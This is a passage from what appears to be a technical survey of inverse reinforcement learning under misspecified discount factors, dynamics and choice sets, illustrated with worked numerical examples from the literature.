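The learner infers too low a reward for the far road because it assumes the walker is more patient than he is, and this makes its predictions wrong when the road changes. If the town shortens the far road to two steps, the walker, whose γ is 0.7, values it at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and takes it 75 per cent of the time. The learner, using γ = 0.95 and an inferred reward of 0.88, values it at 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84. It therefore predicts that he will take the road 46 per cent of the time and recommends against building the shortcut.

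The error grows with the delay. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the walker's is 0.98, the learner values a prize on the fifth step at 96 per cent of its true value and a prize on the hundredth step at 37 per cent. Larger errors are likely in practice because, as Skalse and Abate point out, published estimates of how fast people discount vary widely.

### Why no error is small enough

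At the fork, a small error in γ causes a small error in θ, but this isn't guaranteed when every reward function is possible. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that if potential shaping never changes the policy a behavioural model predicts, the model fails their all-or-nothing test for any error in γ, however small. Potential shaping never changes the policies predicted by optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy, and the same should be true of almost any model with exponential discounting.

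Their 2024 theorem replaces the all-or-nothing test with the STARC distance, and it covers every environment in which at least one choice affects what happens next. If the learner assumes γ₁ and the demonstrator uses a different γ₂, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward, whichever discount factor is used to compare them.

The reason is that potential shaping cancels out only under the discount factor for which it was designed. Shaping under γ₁ adds γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step. A planner that discounts at γ₂ and passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on then collects an additional

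−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …].

The first term is the same for every policy. The rest is equivalent to a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂) × Φ(s) each time the planner arrives in state s. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, the planner gains about 10 per visit. If the discount factors differ by only 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 has the same effect.

Skalse and Abate use three states to illustrate the effect of a wrong discount factor. With numbers added, suppose a woman can walk home directly or through a park, and the direct route is worth 5 more to her. Add 990 to the reward for entering the park and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it. At γ = 0.99 the changes cancel, because the loss comes one step later and counts as 990, so a learner that assumes 0.99 cannot tell the altered reward from the original. At γ = 0.98 the loss counts as 980,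 so the park gains 10 and becomes the better route. Reversing both signs would make the park 10 worse instead.

The limit of 0.5 comes from a pair of opposite rewards. One consists only of shaping under the demonstrator's discount factor, 0.98, and the other is the same reward with all signs reversed. A demonstrator with either reward behaves as if every reward were zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. The learner observes the same behaviour and returns the same reward in both cases, and no reward can be closer than 0.5 to both. If the rewards are judged at the demonstrator's factor instead, the learner's own ambiguity causes the failure, as in the park example.

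### Which restrictions on the reward help

Few people would gain 990 by entering a park and lose 1,000 by leaving it. A learner can exclude such reward functions by considering only a restricted set, provided that set contains the true one. Three restrictions seem natural.

Rewarding only a single step removes the proof's counterexamples, but a wrong γ can still mislead a planner when outcomes are random, as in the flooded road example.

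Knowing that rewards are sparse, with only the prizes at the fork carrying any, does not protect the learner from assuming the wrong discount factor. Adding 100 to the near prize and 100/0.95⁴, or about 122.8, to the far one raises the value of both roads by 100 at γ = 0.95, so the walker behaves as before. But at γ = 0.94 the altered far road is worth 98.2 and the near one 101, so the near road is better, although with the original prizes the far road is worth much more. The learner avoids this error if it knows the value of one prize, as it did in the earlier examples.

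**Bounded rewards.** If every reward in the park example must lie between −1 and 1, the potential can be at most 2. The error is then at most 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which matters only if the two routes are almost equally good. But bounds help much less when consequences last a long time.

Consider a loan that brings a benefit of 0.99 in the first month, 0.98 in the second and so on down to 0 in the hundredth, after which the borrower pays 1 every month for ever. Someone who discounts at 0.99 a month is indifferent to this loan, while someone who discounts at 0.98 gains 21.7 from it and, with β = 0.1, takes it 90 per cent of the time. A learner that knows the benefits but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 would infer from this that each payment costs the borrower 0.41 instead of 1. A payment five years away has 55 per cent of its full weight at a discount factor of 0.99 and 30 per cent at 0.98.

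The practical risk therefore depends less on the size of the error in γ than on how long the consequences last and what the learner already knows about the reward. The theorem does not contradict Hong and colleagues' bound on the harm from myopia, because that bound excludes the shaped alternatives by assumption.

### Preferences that reverse with time

So far the demonstrator has had a constant discount factor that the learner got wrong. Many behavioural studies suggest that people do not discount at a constant rate, and that hyperbolic discounting fits their choices better. It gives a reward at delay d the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and then more gently.

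Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person prefers the immediate $100. From a month away, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. No constant daily discount factor fits both choices, because the first requires a factor below 0.909 and the second a factor above it. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes such reversals.

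A person whose preferences change can plan in several ways. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates such a change with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefit one step after that gives 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the whole plan is initially worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. At the gym door, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home, which is worth 0, is better.

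| Planner | How it deals with the reversal | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the preferences it had at the start | Buys and exercises |
| Naive | Expects its present preferences to last | Buys, then goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it will change its mind | Does not buy |

All three kinds of planner behave alike under exponential discounting. If they behave differently from one another under hyperbolic discounting, a learner needs to know how an agent plans as well as how it discounts.

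Assuming a constant discount factor leads to strange conclusions about the naive planner. If its choices have Boltzmann noise with β = 1, it buys the membership 73 per cent of the time and, having bought it, exercises 27 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 and values going home at 0 infers that buying a membership has a reward of 1 and that a workout, including its benefits, is worth −1. A planner optimising these rewards would keep buying memberships and never exercise. Under the true rewards with γ = 0.95, buying a membership and exercising is worth 10.9.

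### Inferring what an inconsistent person wants

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for such behaviour. Given a demonstrator's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination of tastes, beliefs, noise level, value of k and type of discounting (naive, sophisticated or none). Their demonstrators walk through a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One demonstrator skips the nearer doughnut shop and heads for the café, but enters the other doughnut shop on the way.

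Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and k is 1. One doughnut shop is three steps from the start, another is four steps away on the route to the café, and the café is six steps away. A naive walker sets out for the café only if its value divided by 7 is more than 10/4, so it must be worth more than 17.5. When he reaches the second doughnut shop, the café is still two steps away, and he stops for a doughnut only if the café's value divided by 3 is less than 10. A naive walker who makes this detour must therefore value the café at between 17.5 and 30. A learner that allowed only for noise would have to treat one part of the walk as a mistake.

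Evans and colleagues' learner also inferred that either the walker was naive and valued the café somewhat more than the doughnuts, or his choices were very noisy. In another case, where the demonstrator took a long route to the café, it inferred that she might have been avoiding temptation or heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

In a third test, the demonstrator chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The learner put the probability that he preferred the café at 0.59, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred that he preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same three walks, 27 also thought he preferred the café. This is weak support, because it is hardly different from an even split.

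Two other experiments tested how people explain such walks. In one, 120 people who knew that the demonstrator had accurate beliefs and had previously gone to the café rated temptation as the best explanation for the detours. In the other, 71 people saw a single walk without this background, and more often suggested a mistaken belief or a simple preference for the shop he entered. The learner also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, because time inconsistency explains the walk only for a narrow range of tastes.

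These experiments show that the learner's reasoning resembles ordinary human judgement. They don't show that its conclusions are correct, because nobody knew a real person's preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

Even a learner with the right model of hyperbolic discounting may be unable to tell from behaviour which reward a planner has. Suppose the noisy naive planner in the gym example instead gets +1 for buying a membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefit. At the outset, buying is still worth 1 more than going home, and at the gym, exercising is still worth 1 less than going home, so the two rewards produce identical behaviour. At γ = 0.95, however, exercising is best under the original reward, while buying a membership and going home is best under the new one.

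Skalse and Abate prove that the noisy versions of all three planners have this problem in nearly every environment that always ends within a limited number of steps, whenever the weight that the demonstrator gives to the next step differs from γ. For any true reward, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ, so the problem remains even with unlimited data and an exact model of the demonstrator. The result also applies to a patient planner acting for an impatient person, when both discount exponentially.

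Additional knowledge about the reward can sometimes help. If the learner knows that the membership costs 1, it can infer from the naive planner's behaviour that the benefit is worth exactly 30 and the exercise −16. Skalse and Abate do not analyse such restricted rewards, and they leave open which of the three planners best describes people. They also do not study a learner that assumes the wrong discount function, but their result implies that such a learner cannot be guaranteed to find the right policy under exponential discounting either.

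Another question is which preferences a planner should serve. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted values as what the person really wants, so on their view a smoker who wishes to quit values smoking less than his behaviour implies. Behaviour alone does not show whether this is right, since the person at the gym door does prefer, at that moment, to go home.

### Telling impatience from indifference

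A learner can't infer both the discount factor and the reward from the original fork alone, because a walker with γ = 0.7 and θ = 3 behaves the same way there as one with γ = 0.95 and θ = 0.88. It can infer both if it also sees the walker choose after the town has shortened the far road to two steps, provided it knows that β is 1 and the near prize is worth 1. From his choices, it can work out that the far road is worth 0.72 to him at its old length and 2.1 at its new one. Dividing the first value by the second gives 0.343, which equals γ³, so γ is 0.7 and θ is 3.

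Several people with the same tastes but different patience can provide similar evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but discount future rewards at different, unknown rates. One of its examples is an intensive care unit where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others.

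Earlier researchers had shown that, in the entropy model, a learner can identify the reward up to a constant by observing two experts with different, known discount factors. A mismatch between discount factors caused the failure in the park, but here it helps. A false potential of 1,000 would not affect the choices of an expert with γ = 0.99, but it would draw an expert with γ = 0.98 to the park. If the second expert is not drawn there, the learner can rule out that potential.

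Yao and colleagues show that this becomes harder when the learner does not know the discount factors. A simple extension of Ng and Russell's linear programming method can assign the same discount factor to several experts who behave differently. The method Yao and colleagues propose first finds the states where the experts' choices can be told apart. It then looks for the reward that maximises the smallest advantage of an expert's action in those states, and repeats this for different guesses at the discount factors.

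In the entropy model, assuming the wrong discount factors provably has one of two effects. Either no reward reproduces all the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong. With more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors was found to allow any reward to fit, so in many cases the data could identify both the discount factors and the reward. If no reward fits, that is useful evidence that the assumed discount factors are wrong.

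All of this depends on the experts sharing a reward, an assumption Yao and colleagues describe as a first step. If two doctors discount the future equally but one cares more about the risks of leaving a patient on a ventilator, a learner that assumes a shared reward may attribute their different decisions to different discount factors.

A person's foresight may also vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on one shared reward. The training for each policy sums the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the reward from later steps. Another network weights the policies in each state to best predict the person's actions.

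They tested this on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. They measured how often the model's most likely action matched the person's in episodes not used for training.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full horizon | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth | 61% | 65% |
| Depth fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
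| Depth varies with the state | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 69% | 79% |

Letting foresight vary improved the predictions, although direct imitation still predicted individual actions better. This improvement is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is more accurate. The rewards learned by the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for the road crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, nearly as high as between repeated runs of the same method. Both methods could have inferred similar but wrong rewards, and Kim and colleagues did not know what the participants wanted, so they could not check.

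Kim and colleagues also checked the inferred planning depth against questionnaires. Anxious people varied their planning depth less when crossing the road, but this link was no longer statistically clear once the researchers accounted for task performance. More impulsive people changed their depth more when a vehicle was near, but this was clear only in the overtaking task, where the measure varied considerably between training runs. As a more direct test, they propose putting the same person under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls.

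## Assuming the wrong dynamics

A false belief about the dynamics can keep a walker off the far road, just as impatience can. Suppose a second walker discounts at 0.95 and values the far prize at 3, but believes that flooding leaves him only a 30 per cent chance of getting through. At the fork, he therefore values the far road at 0.3 × 2.44 = 0.73. If he is optimal, he takes the near road. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he goes far 43 per cent of the time, as often as the walker with a discount factor of 0.7. In fact the road never floods. A learner that uses the true dynamics, and assumes that the walker believes them too, infers a far prize of 0.90.

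Rawat and Rust describe inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics as attempts to infer preferences from choices that depend on people's beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The dynamics people believe in, the dynamics the learner assumes they believe in, and the dynamics of the world where a planner later uses the reward can differ, but most algorithms treat all three as the same.

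### Who is wrong about the world

When the demonstrator holds a false belief and the learner does not know it, the planner copies the mistake. With a far prize of 0.90, it values the far road at 0.73 and takes the near one, which leaves the walker 1.44 worse off. If somebody then tells the walker that the road never floods, he will take the far road 81 per cent of the time, but the learner also wrongly predicts that he will still do so only 43 per cent of the time.

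If the walker is overconfident, the learner instead overestimates the far prize. Suppose the road is open only 30 per cent of the time but the walker thinks it is always open. He goes far 81 per cent of the time, so a learner that knows the true odds must infer a far prize of 10. The planner then sends him down the far road, which is worth 0.73 to him, when the near one is worth 1. If the far road were always open, the planner would pay a toll of 5 to reach a prize that is worth 2.44 to the walker from the fork.

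The outcome is different when the demonstrator knows the true dynamics and the learner does not. Suppose the road is open half the time and the walker knows it, so the far road is worth 1.22 to him and he takes it 56 per cent of the time. A learner that believes the road is always open infers a prize of 1.5. A planner with the same false belief values the far road at 0.8145 × 1.5 = 1.22, which is correct. The errors cancel because the learner chose the reward to fit the behaviour under that belief. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, they always cancel in the environment where the learner watched, as long as the learner explains the behaviour perfectly. The planner's best actions are then the demonstrator's most frequent ones.

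If only the map is corrected, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose an engineer changes the planner's map so that the far road is open only half the time, but leaves the inferred prize at 1.5. The far road's value drops to 0.61, and the planner switches to the near one. The learner has to infer the reward again whenever its dynamics model changes.

Finally, the dynamics can change even if everybody was right about them at first. The logarithmic reward failed in this way when the town shortened the far road to two steps. All three cases arise because behaviour under one set of dynamics leaves part of the reward undetermined, and that part can matter under another set.

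### Why no error in the dynamics is small enough

S′-redistribution keeps the expected reward of every action the same, so it does not affect behaviour under any of the three standard models. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that any two behavioural models unaffected by S′-redistribution, one using the learner's dynamics and the other the demonstrator's, fail the test that requires the same optimal policies if the dynamics differ at all.

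The derivation needs one action with two outcomes. Suppose the far prize is at a stall that the learner believes is open 90 per cent of the time, and arriving there is worth 3.33 when it is open and 0 when it is shut, or 3 on average. Now add M to the reward for finding the stall open and take 9M from the reward for finding it shut. The average changes by

0.9 × M − 0.1 × 9M = 0,

so a demonstrator with the same belief behaves as before, and no amount of data can tell the learner which reward is the true one. If the stall is in fact open 80 per cent of the time, the average changes by

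0.8 × M − 0.2 × 9M = −M.

Arriving at the stall is worth 2.67 under the original reward, but −7.33 under the altered reward with M = 10 and 12.67 with M = −10. In general, suppose the learner believes the first outcome has probability p when it is really q. Adding M to that outcome's reward and adjusting the other so that the average stays the same under p changes the true average by M × (q − p)/(1 − p). Even if the true probability is 89.9% and the learner believes it is 90%, the average falls by M/100, and M can be arbitrarily large.

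The 2024 theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that even nearly correct dynamics cannot guarantee a nearly correct policy ordering when every reward function is possible. If the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to lie within any STARC distance below 0.5 of the true one, whichever dynamics are used to compare the two rewards. As with the discount factor, the limit of 0.5 comes from a pair of opposite rewards. Here they are the reward that consists only of the change above, with M = 1, and its negative. Both make all policies equally good under the 90 per cent dynamics, but they rank policies in opposite orders under the 80 per cent dynamics. The two sets of dynamics need to differ for only one action in one state, because a large enough redistribution there makes a policy's value depend mainly on how often it takes that action.

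Skalse and Abate also give a less contrived example. An agent moves on a grid whose edges wrap around. On slippery ground, a step to the right takes it right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. They describe two rewards that are identical on slippery ground and opposite on firm ground. One such pair is easy to construct. The first reward is 1 for every rightward move, straight or diagonal, and −1 for every leftward move. The second is −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground, the expected reward for a step to the right is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the first and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second, and for a step up it is 0 under both. On firm ground, where every move is straight, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

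The problem is worse for outcomes to which the learner assigns zero probability, because the observed behaviour puts no limit on their reward. If the learner's model rules out floods on the far road, the learner may assign any reward to being caught in one, and a planner that encounters a flood will act on that reward.

### Which restrictions limit the damage

Bounding the reward helps, as it does with the discount factor. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the part taken from the shut stall can be at most 2, so M can be at most 0.22. The error of ten percentage points then shifts the value of arriving by at most 0.22, and an error of a tenth of a point shifts it by at most 0.002. The harm is now proportional to the error, which is why Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' bound for false beliefs about dynamics. But the shift applies at every step, so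 an agent that repeats the action at γ = 0.95 can accumulate up to 20 times as much.

Letting the reward depend only on the state and action helps less than one might expect, because redistribution can still be combined with potential shaping. Suppose a walker who steps onto the far road reaches its first stop 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise the walk ends. We add 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55 to the reward for stepping onto the road, and subtract 10 from the reward of every action at the first stop. For a planner who believes the 90 per cent figure, the two changes cancel. If the true figure is 80 per cent, a planner who uses it expects to lose only 7.6 at the first stop, so the far road looks 0.95 better than it is.

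### Inferring what the demonstrator believes

A learner can infer only the product of the walker's belief and the prize's value from his choices at the fork. A 30 per cent chance of a prize worth 3 produces the same behaviour as a certain prize worth 0.9, so watching him for longer does not separate them, but a second task with a known reward does. If the prize at the end of the far road is known to be worth 5 to him, and he believes he has a 30 per cent chance of getting it, the road is worth 0.3 × 0.8145 × 5 = 1.22 and he takes it 56 per cent of the time. A learner that knows β can work out the 30 per cent from this rate, and then the original prize's value of 3.

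Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) apply this idea to entire models of the dynamics in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* An action can be poor in the real world and still be nearly optimal according to what the person believes about the world. Their method observes a person on tasks with known rewards and infers the dynamics that would best explain the person's actions. It then uses these inferred dynamics, instead of the real ones, to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. The same model can help someone steer a machine, with software that infers which result the person expected from a command and issues the command that produces it. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, Reddy and colleagues found that the method captured people's intentions more accurately than assuming that their beliefs about the dynamics were correct.

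The method assumes that people pursue only the known rewards in the tasks used to learn their beliefs, and that they bring the same beliefs to the next task. If the walker avoids the far road because it is ugly, the learner will attribute this to a fear of floods and then overestimate every prize along that road. Beliefs also change with experience. A walker who takes the far road on 43 per cent of his walks will soon notice that it never floods, so his early and late walks need different models. False beliefs last longest about the roads people rarely take, and the learner has the least data on those roads.

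### Training against an opponent

Another response is to leave the mismatch uncorrected and look for behaviour that tolerates it. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2021) study an expert who demonstrates under one set of dynamics and a learner that trains under another, such as an imperfect simulator. The expert and the learner both follow the entropy model. Viano and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward the learner's policy loses, which grows in proportion to the gap between the two sets of dynamics. To measure the gap, they add up the differences in next-state probabilities for each action and take the largest total. For example, changing the probabilities of two next states from 90 and 10 per cent to 80 and 20 gives a gap of 0.2.

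The bound does not contradict the theorem above, because it applies to a policy's performance rather than the distance between rewards, and it scales with the largest reward. It is also loose. The standard argument of this kind multiplies the gap by the largest reward and by γ/(1 − γ)², which is 380 at γ = 0.95. For rewards between −1 and 1, a gap of 0.2 then allows a loss of 76, although every policy's return lies between −20 and 20.

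Their algorithm trains the learner against an imaginary opponent that, with a fixed probability, chooses the action in the learner's place and tries to do as much harm as possible. A policy that does well against this opponent also tends to do well under wrong dynamics, because in both cases actions do not lead where they should. In simulated tasks with finite and continuous state spaces, the robust learner performed more stably under mismatched dynamics than the standard entropy method.

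Planning against an opponent can make the learner too cautious. Suppose a path along a cliff reaches a prize worth 3 on the third step, and a path inland reaches it on the fifth. After discounting, the cliff path is worth 2.71 and the inland path 2.44. A fall carries a penalty of 10. A planner that allows for a 10 per cent chance of an interfering push values the cliff path at about 0.9 × 2.71 − 1 = 1.44 and walks inland. If the ground is firm, it loses 0.27 and gains nothing from the detour. Somebody has to choose the opponent's strength beforehand, and a sensible choice depends on the size of the mismatch, which the learner does not know.

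### Using a reward in a new environment

Transfer, the use of a reward under dynamics other than those in which the learner inferred it, can fail even when every assumption is correct. If the stall is open 90 per cent of the time, and learner and walker both know it, the learner cannot tell the true reward from one that adds M when the stall is open and subtracts 9M when it is closed, because the changes cancel on average. If the stall later changes its hours, they no longer cancel, and the inferred value of arriving there can be anything because M can be any number. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models can guarantee even the right optimal policies for arbitrary new dynamics or a new discount factor, with or without misspecification.

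Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions that rank all policies the same way under any dynamics, even though scaling and shaping cannot turn one into the other. In both, only one action in one state gives any reward. The first function gives 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it ends up in a second state, and the second function swaps these amounts. Under both functions, the better policy is the one that takes this action more often, whatever the transition probabilities. A learner that knew the reward had this form could therefore mix up the two amounts and still rank policies correctly under any dynamics.

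Without such knowledge, the learner can watch the demonstrator in more than one environment. If a stall is open 90 per cent of the time, adding M to the reward for finding it open and subtracting 9M from the reward for finding it closed leaves the walker's behaviour unchanged. If it is open 80 per cent of the time, the amount subtracted must be 4M. Only M = 0 satisfies both conditions, so a learner that sees how much the walker values arriving under each set of opening hours can solve for both rewards and predict his behaviour under any other hours.

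The two environments have to differ enough, or a small error in one estimated value can cause a much larger error in the prediction. Suppose the learner estimates the value of arriving at the stall that is open 90 per cent of the time as 3.05 instead of 3, and gets the second stall's value right. The true value of arriving at a stall open 20 per cent of the time is 0.67. The learner predicts 0.37 if the second stall is open 80 per cent of the time, and 0.63 if it is open half the time.

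Villin and colleagues summarise earlier theory on the entropy model with rewards that depend on state and action, which showed that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough to determine the reward up to a constant. In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour made "sufficiently different" precise. For each environment, they took the set of reward changes that leave behaviour there unchanged, and they measured the angles between these sets. If the sets are nearly the same, a reward learned in one environment works well in the other, but observing behaviour in both adds little. If they are very different, a reward learned in one environment may fail in the other, but a reward learned from both works anywhere.

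### Choosing where to watch

Demonstrations take people's time, but a laboratory can often easily change a simulated road or the weight of an object, so Villin and colleagues let the learner choose its environments. The learner uses the curvature described earlier to add up how much information the demonstrations so far have given about each direction of the reward. It then picks the environment that offers the most information about the directions for which it has the least.

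These calculations depend on the reward, which the learner does not yet know, so it begins with a warm-up phase, going through the environments in turn until its estimate is good enough to start choosing. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst loss over the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. Going through the environments in turn for the whole run has no such guarantee. If one environment in a hundred is informative, 99 out of 100 demonstrations come from the others. An environment outside the available set has an additional loss from the directions that none of the available ones reveal, and further demonstrations do not reduce it.

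In the experiments, letting the learner choose which environment to see demonstrations in helped mainly when some environments were alike and others were unlike the rest. In that mixed set, after 100 demonstrations, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13 for a learner that chose from the start, 0.20 for one that took turns between environments and 0.24 for one that stayed in a single environment. A learner that began with a warm-up phase, as the theory requires, got 0.14, so the warm-up was unnecessary in these environments. When all ten environments gave the same information, every method did about equally well, including plain imitation. When they were all about equally different from each other, choosing did about as well as taking turns.

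In a second test, the agent walked through 100 random mazes towards three goals of different value. The learner that chose mazes from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An entropy-maximising demonstrator wanders evenly through such a maze, so the learner can infer that no ordinary square is worth more than another.

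The guarantee that Villin and colleagues give for a misspecified demonstrator holds only if a single reward, close to the true one, explains the demonstrator's behaviour in all the environments. A wrong noise level amounts to rescaling the reward, so it meets this condition, but only if the error is tiny. With the settings of the experiments (100 steps and an inverse temperature of 20), two rewards count as close only if the distance between them is at most about 0.000005, while each can have a length of up to 1. The proof therefore shows that the method tolerates very small deviations, but it gives little assurance about people.

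False beliefs about the dynamics usually fail the condition altogether. The walker who fears floods behaves at the original fork as if the prize were worth 0.90. If the town opens a two-step road that he trusts, he takes it 86 per cent of the time, as someone who values the prize at 3 would. No single prize value explains both choices. A learner that observes both can notice the inconsistency but cannot identify its cause from that alone, because an impatient walker would also produce one.

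### What behaviour reveals about beliefs

Learning a demonstrator's preferences from many environments also requires the demonstrator to understand each one. Nobody can show a preference between two roads in a maze without knowing where they lead. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can infer from behaviour about an agent's beliefs about its environment. The paper is motivated by AI systems, but it describes the agent only as something that chooses the best action according to an internal model of cause and effect.

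The assumptions are generous to the observer, which knows what the agent is trying to achieve and sees the results. The agent correctly predicts the effect of every action in the environment where the observer watches it. The question is what the agent will do after somebody intervenes in that environment.

In Bellot and colleagues' example, a system chooses between two treatments and sees whether the patient's blood pressure is high or low. The first treatment helps 60 per cent of patients and the second 40 per cent, so the system prefers the first. They construct two internal models that match every probability observed so far but differ on what happens if all patients take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In one model, the first treatment would then help 80 per cent of patients and the second 20 per cent. In the other, the first would help 40 per cent and the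 second 80 per cent. Either model could be guiding the system, and its past choices do not show which.

Behaviour still narrows the possibilities in this example: the advantage of the first treatment under the intervention must lie between −0.4 and 0.8, whereas without any data it could lie between −1 and 1. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when the observer can rule an action out, which is easier if the condition that the intervention imposes was already common. Suppose 90 per cent of patients already had the blood pressure that the intervention imposes, and among them one treatment helped 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent. After the intervention, the better treatment then helps at least 72 per cent of patients and the other at most 28 per cent, whatever the internal model, so the system will not choose the second.

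Whether the reward inferred by inverse reinforcement learning is enough depends on its use. A planner that acts on a person's behalf and knows the new dynamics needs only that person's reward, not their beliefs about the dynamics. An economist predicting how people will respond to a new tax also needs their beliefs about its effects, which even a perfectly inferred reward does not provide.

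## Assuming the wrong set of options

The walker who fears floods knows that the far road exists, but another walker might never have noticed the turning. He would also take the near road on every walk, and his choice would show nothing about the far prize. A learner that assumes he saw both roads and chose well estimates the far prize at 1.23 at most, the same underestimate as for the impatient walker. The learner can make this mistake even if it has his discount factor, his noise and his beliefs about the roads exactly right, because it assumes the wrong set of options.

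### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating almost any kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. A person who switches a robot off chooses between doing that and letting it continue. Even a carpet nobody has walked on counts as feedback, because the people who live with it could have walked across it but went round it.

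To use such a choice, the learner needs the set C and a rule ψ (psi), called the grounding function, that translates each option into robot behaviour. Switching off, for example, translates into the robot's path so far, followed by standing still. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and r(ψ(c)) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for (or its average, if c could stand for several behaviours). The options the person did not choose enter only through the sum, so an error about them changes the meaning of the same choice.

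When somebody compares two trajectories on a screen, the set of options is known because the learner showed them both. In most other cases the set is implicit and the learner has to guess it. If nobody presses the off switch, the formula counts this as approval, but a person who has left the room could not have pressed it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the same formula and fixes the sets in advance.

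### The shopper who saw one pack

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the assumed set of options is wrong. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it.

Suppose a shopper buys a flashy pack, and the learner thinks it equally likely that flashy packaging is worth +1 or −1 to her. It gives the dull pack a value of 0 and assumes β = 1. If it believes that she saw both packs, the purchase has a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, if she likes flashy packaging, and 27 per cent if she dislikes it. Its belief that she likes it therefore rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If it knows that she saw only the flashy pack, the purchase has a probability of 1 either way, and its belief stays at 50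 per cent. With each further purchase, a learner that assumes she saw both packs becomes surer that she likes flashy packaging.

### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by two features. The letter in each label shows which sets contain the best option, the one the person would like most out of both sets. In the A classes it is in both sets, and in the B classes it is only in the learner's. The number shows whether the learner's set omits some of the person's options (1), includes extra ones (2), or does both (3). B1 cannot occur, because a set that only omits options cannot contain one the person lacks. The classification also leaves out cases where the person chooses something outside the learner's set, since the learner would then notice its error and could revert to a safe policy.

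The canteen gives an example of each. The learner starts out thinking that the diner's values for curry, soup and sandwich are equally likely to be 3, 2 and 0, which are her true values, or 0, 1 and 3. It assumes β = 1 and sees one lunch, at which she takes the best dish available to her. The last two columns give the probability the learner then assigns to her true values.

| Class | Open to her | Learner assumes | She takes | Belief with the right set | Belief with the assumed set |
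|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | all three | curry, soup | curry | 94% | 73% |
| A2 | curry, soup | all three | curry | 73% | 94% |
| A3 | curry, soup | curry, sandwich | curry | 73% | 95% |
| B2 | soup, sandwich | all three | soup | 88% | 69% |
| B3 | soup, sandwich | curry, soup | soup | 88% | 27% |

In the A2 case the error helps, because the learner infers that she turned down a sandwich she never saw, and she would have turned it down. In the B3 case the learner infers that she passed over the curry, which had sold out, so its estimate now favours the opposite of her tastes.

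### Random sets in a gridworld

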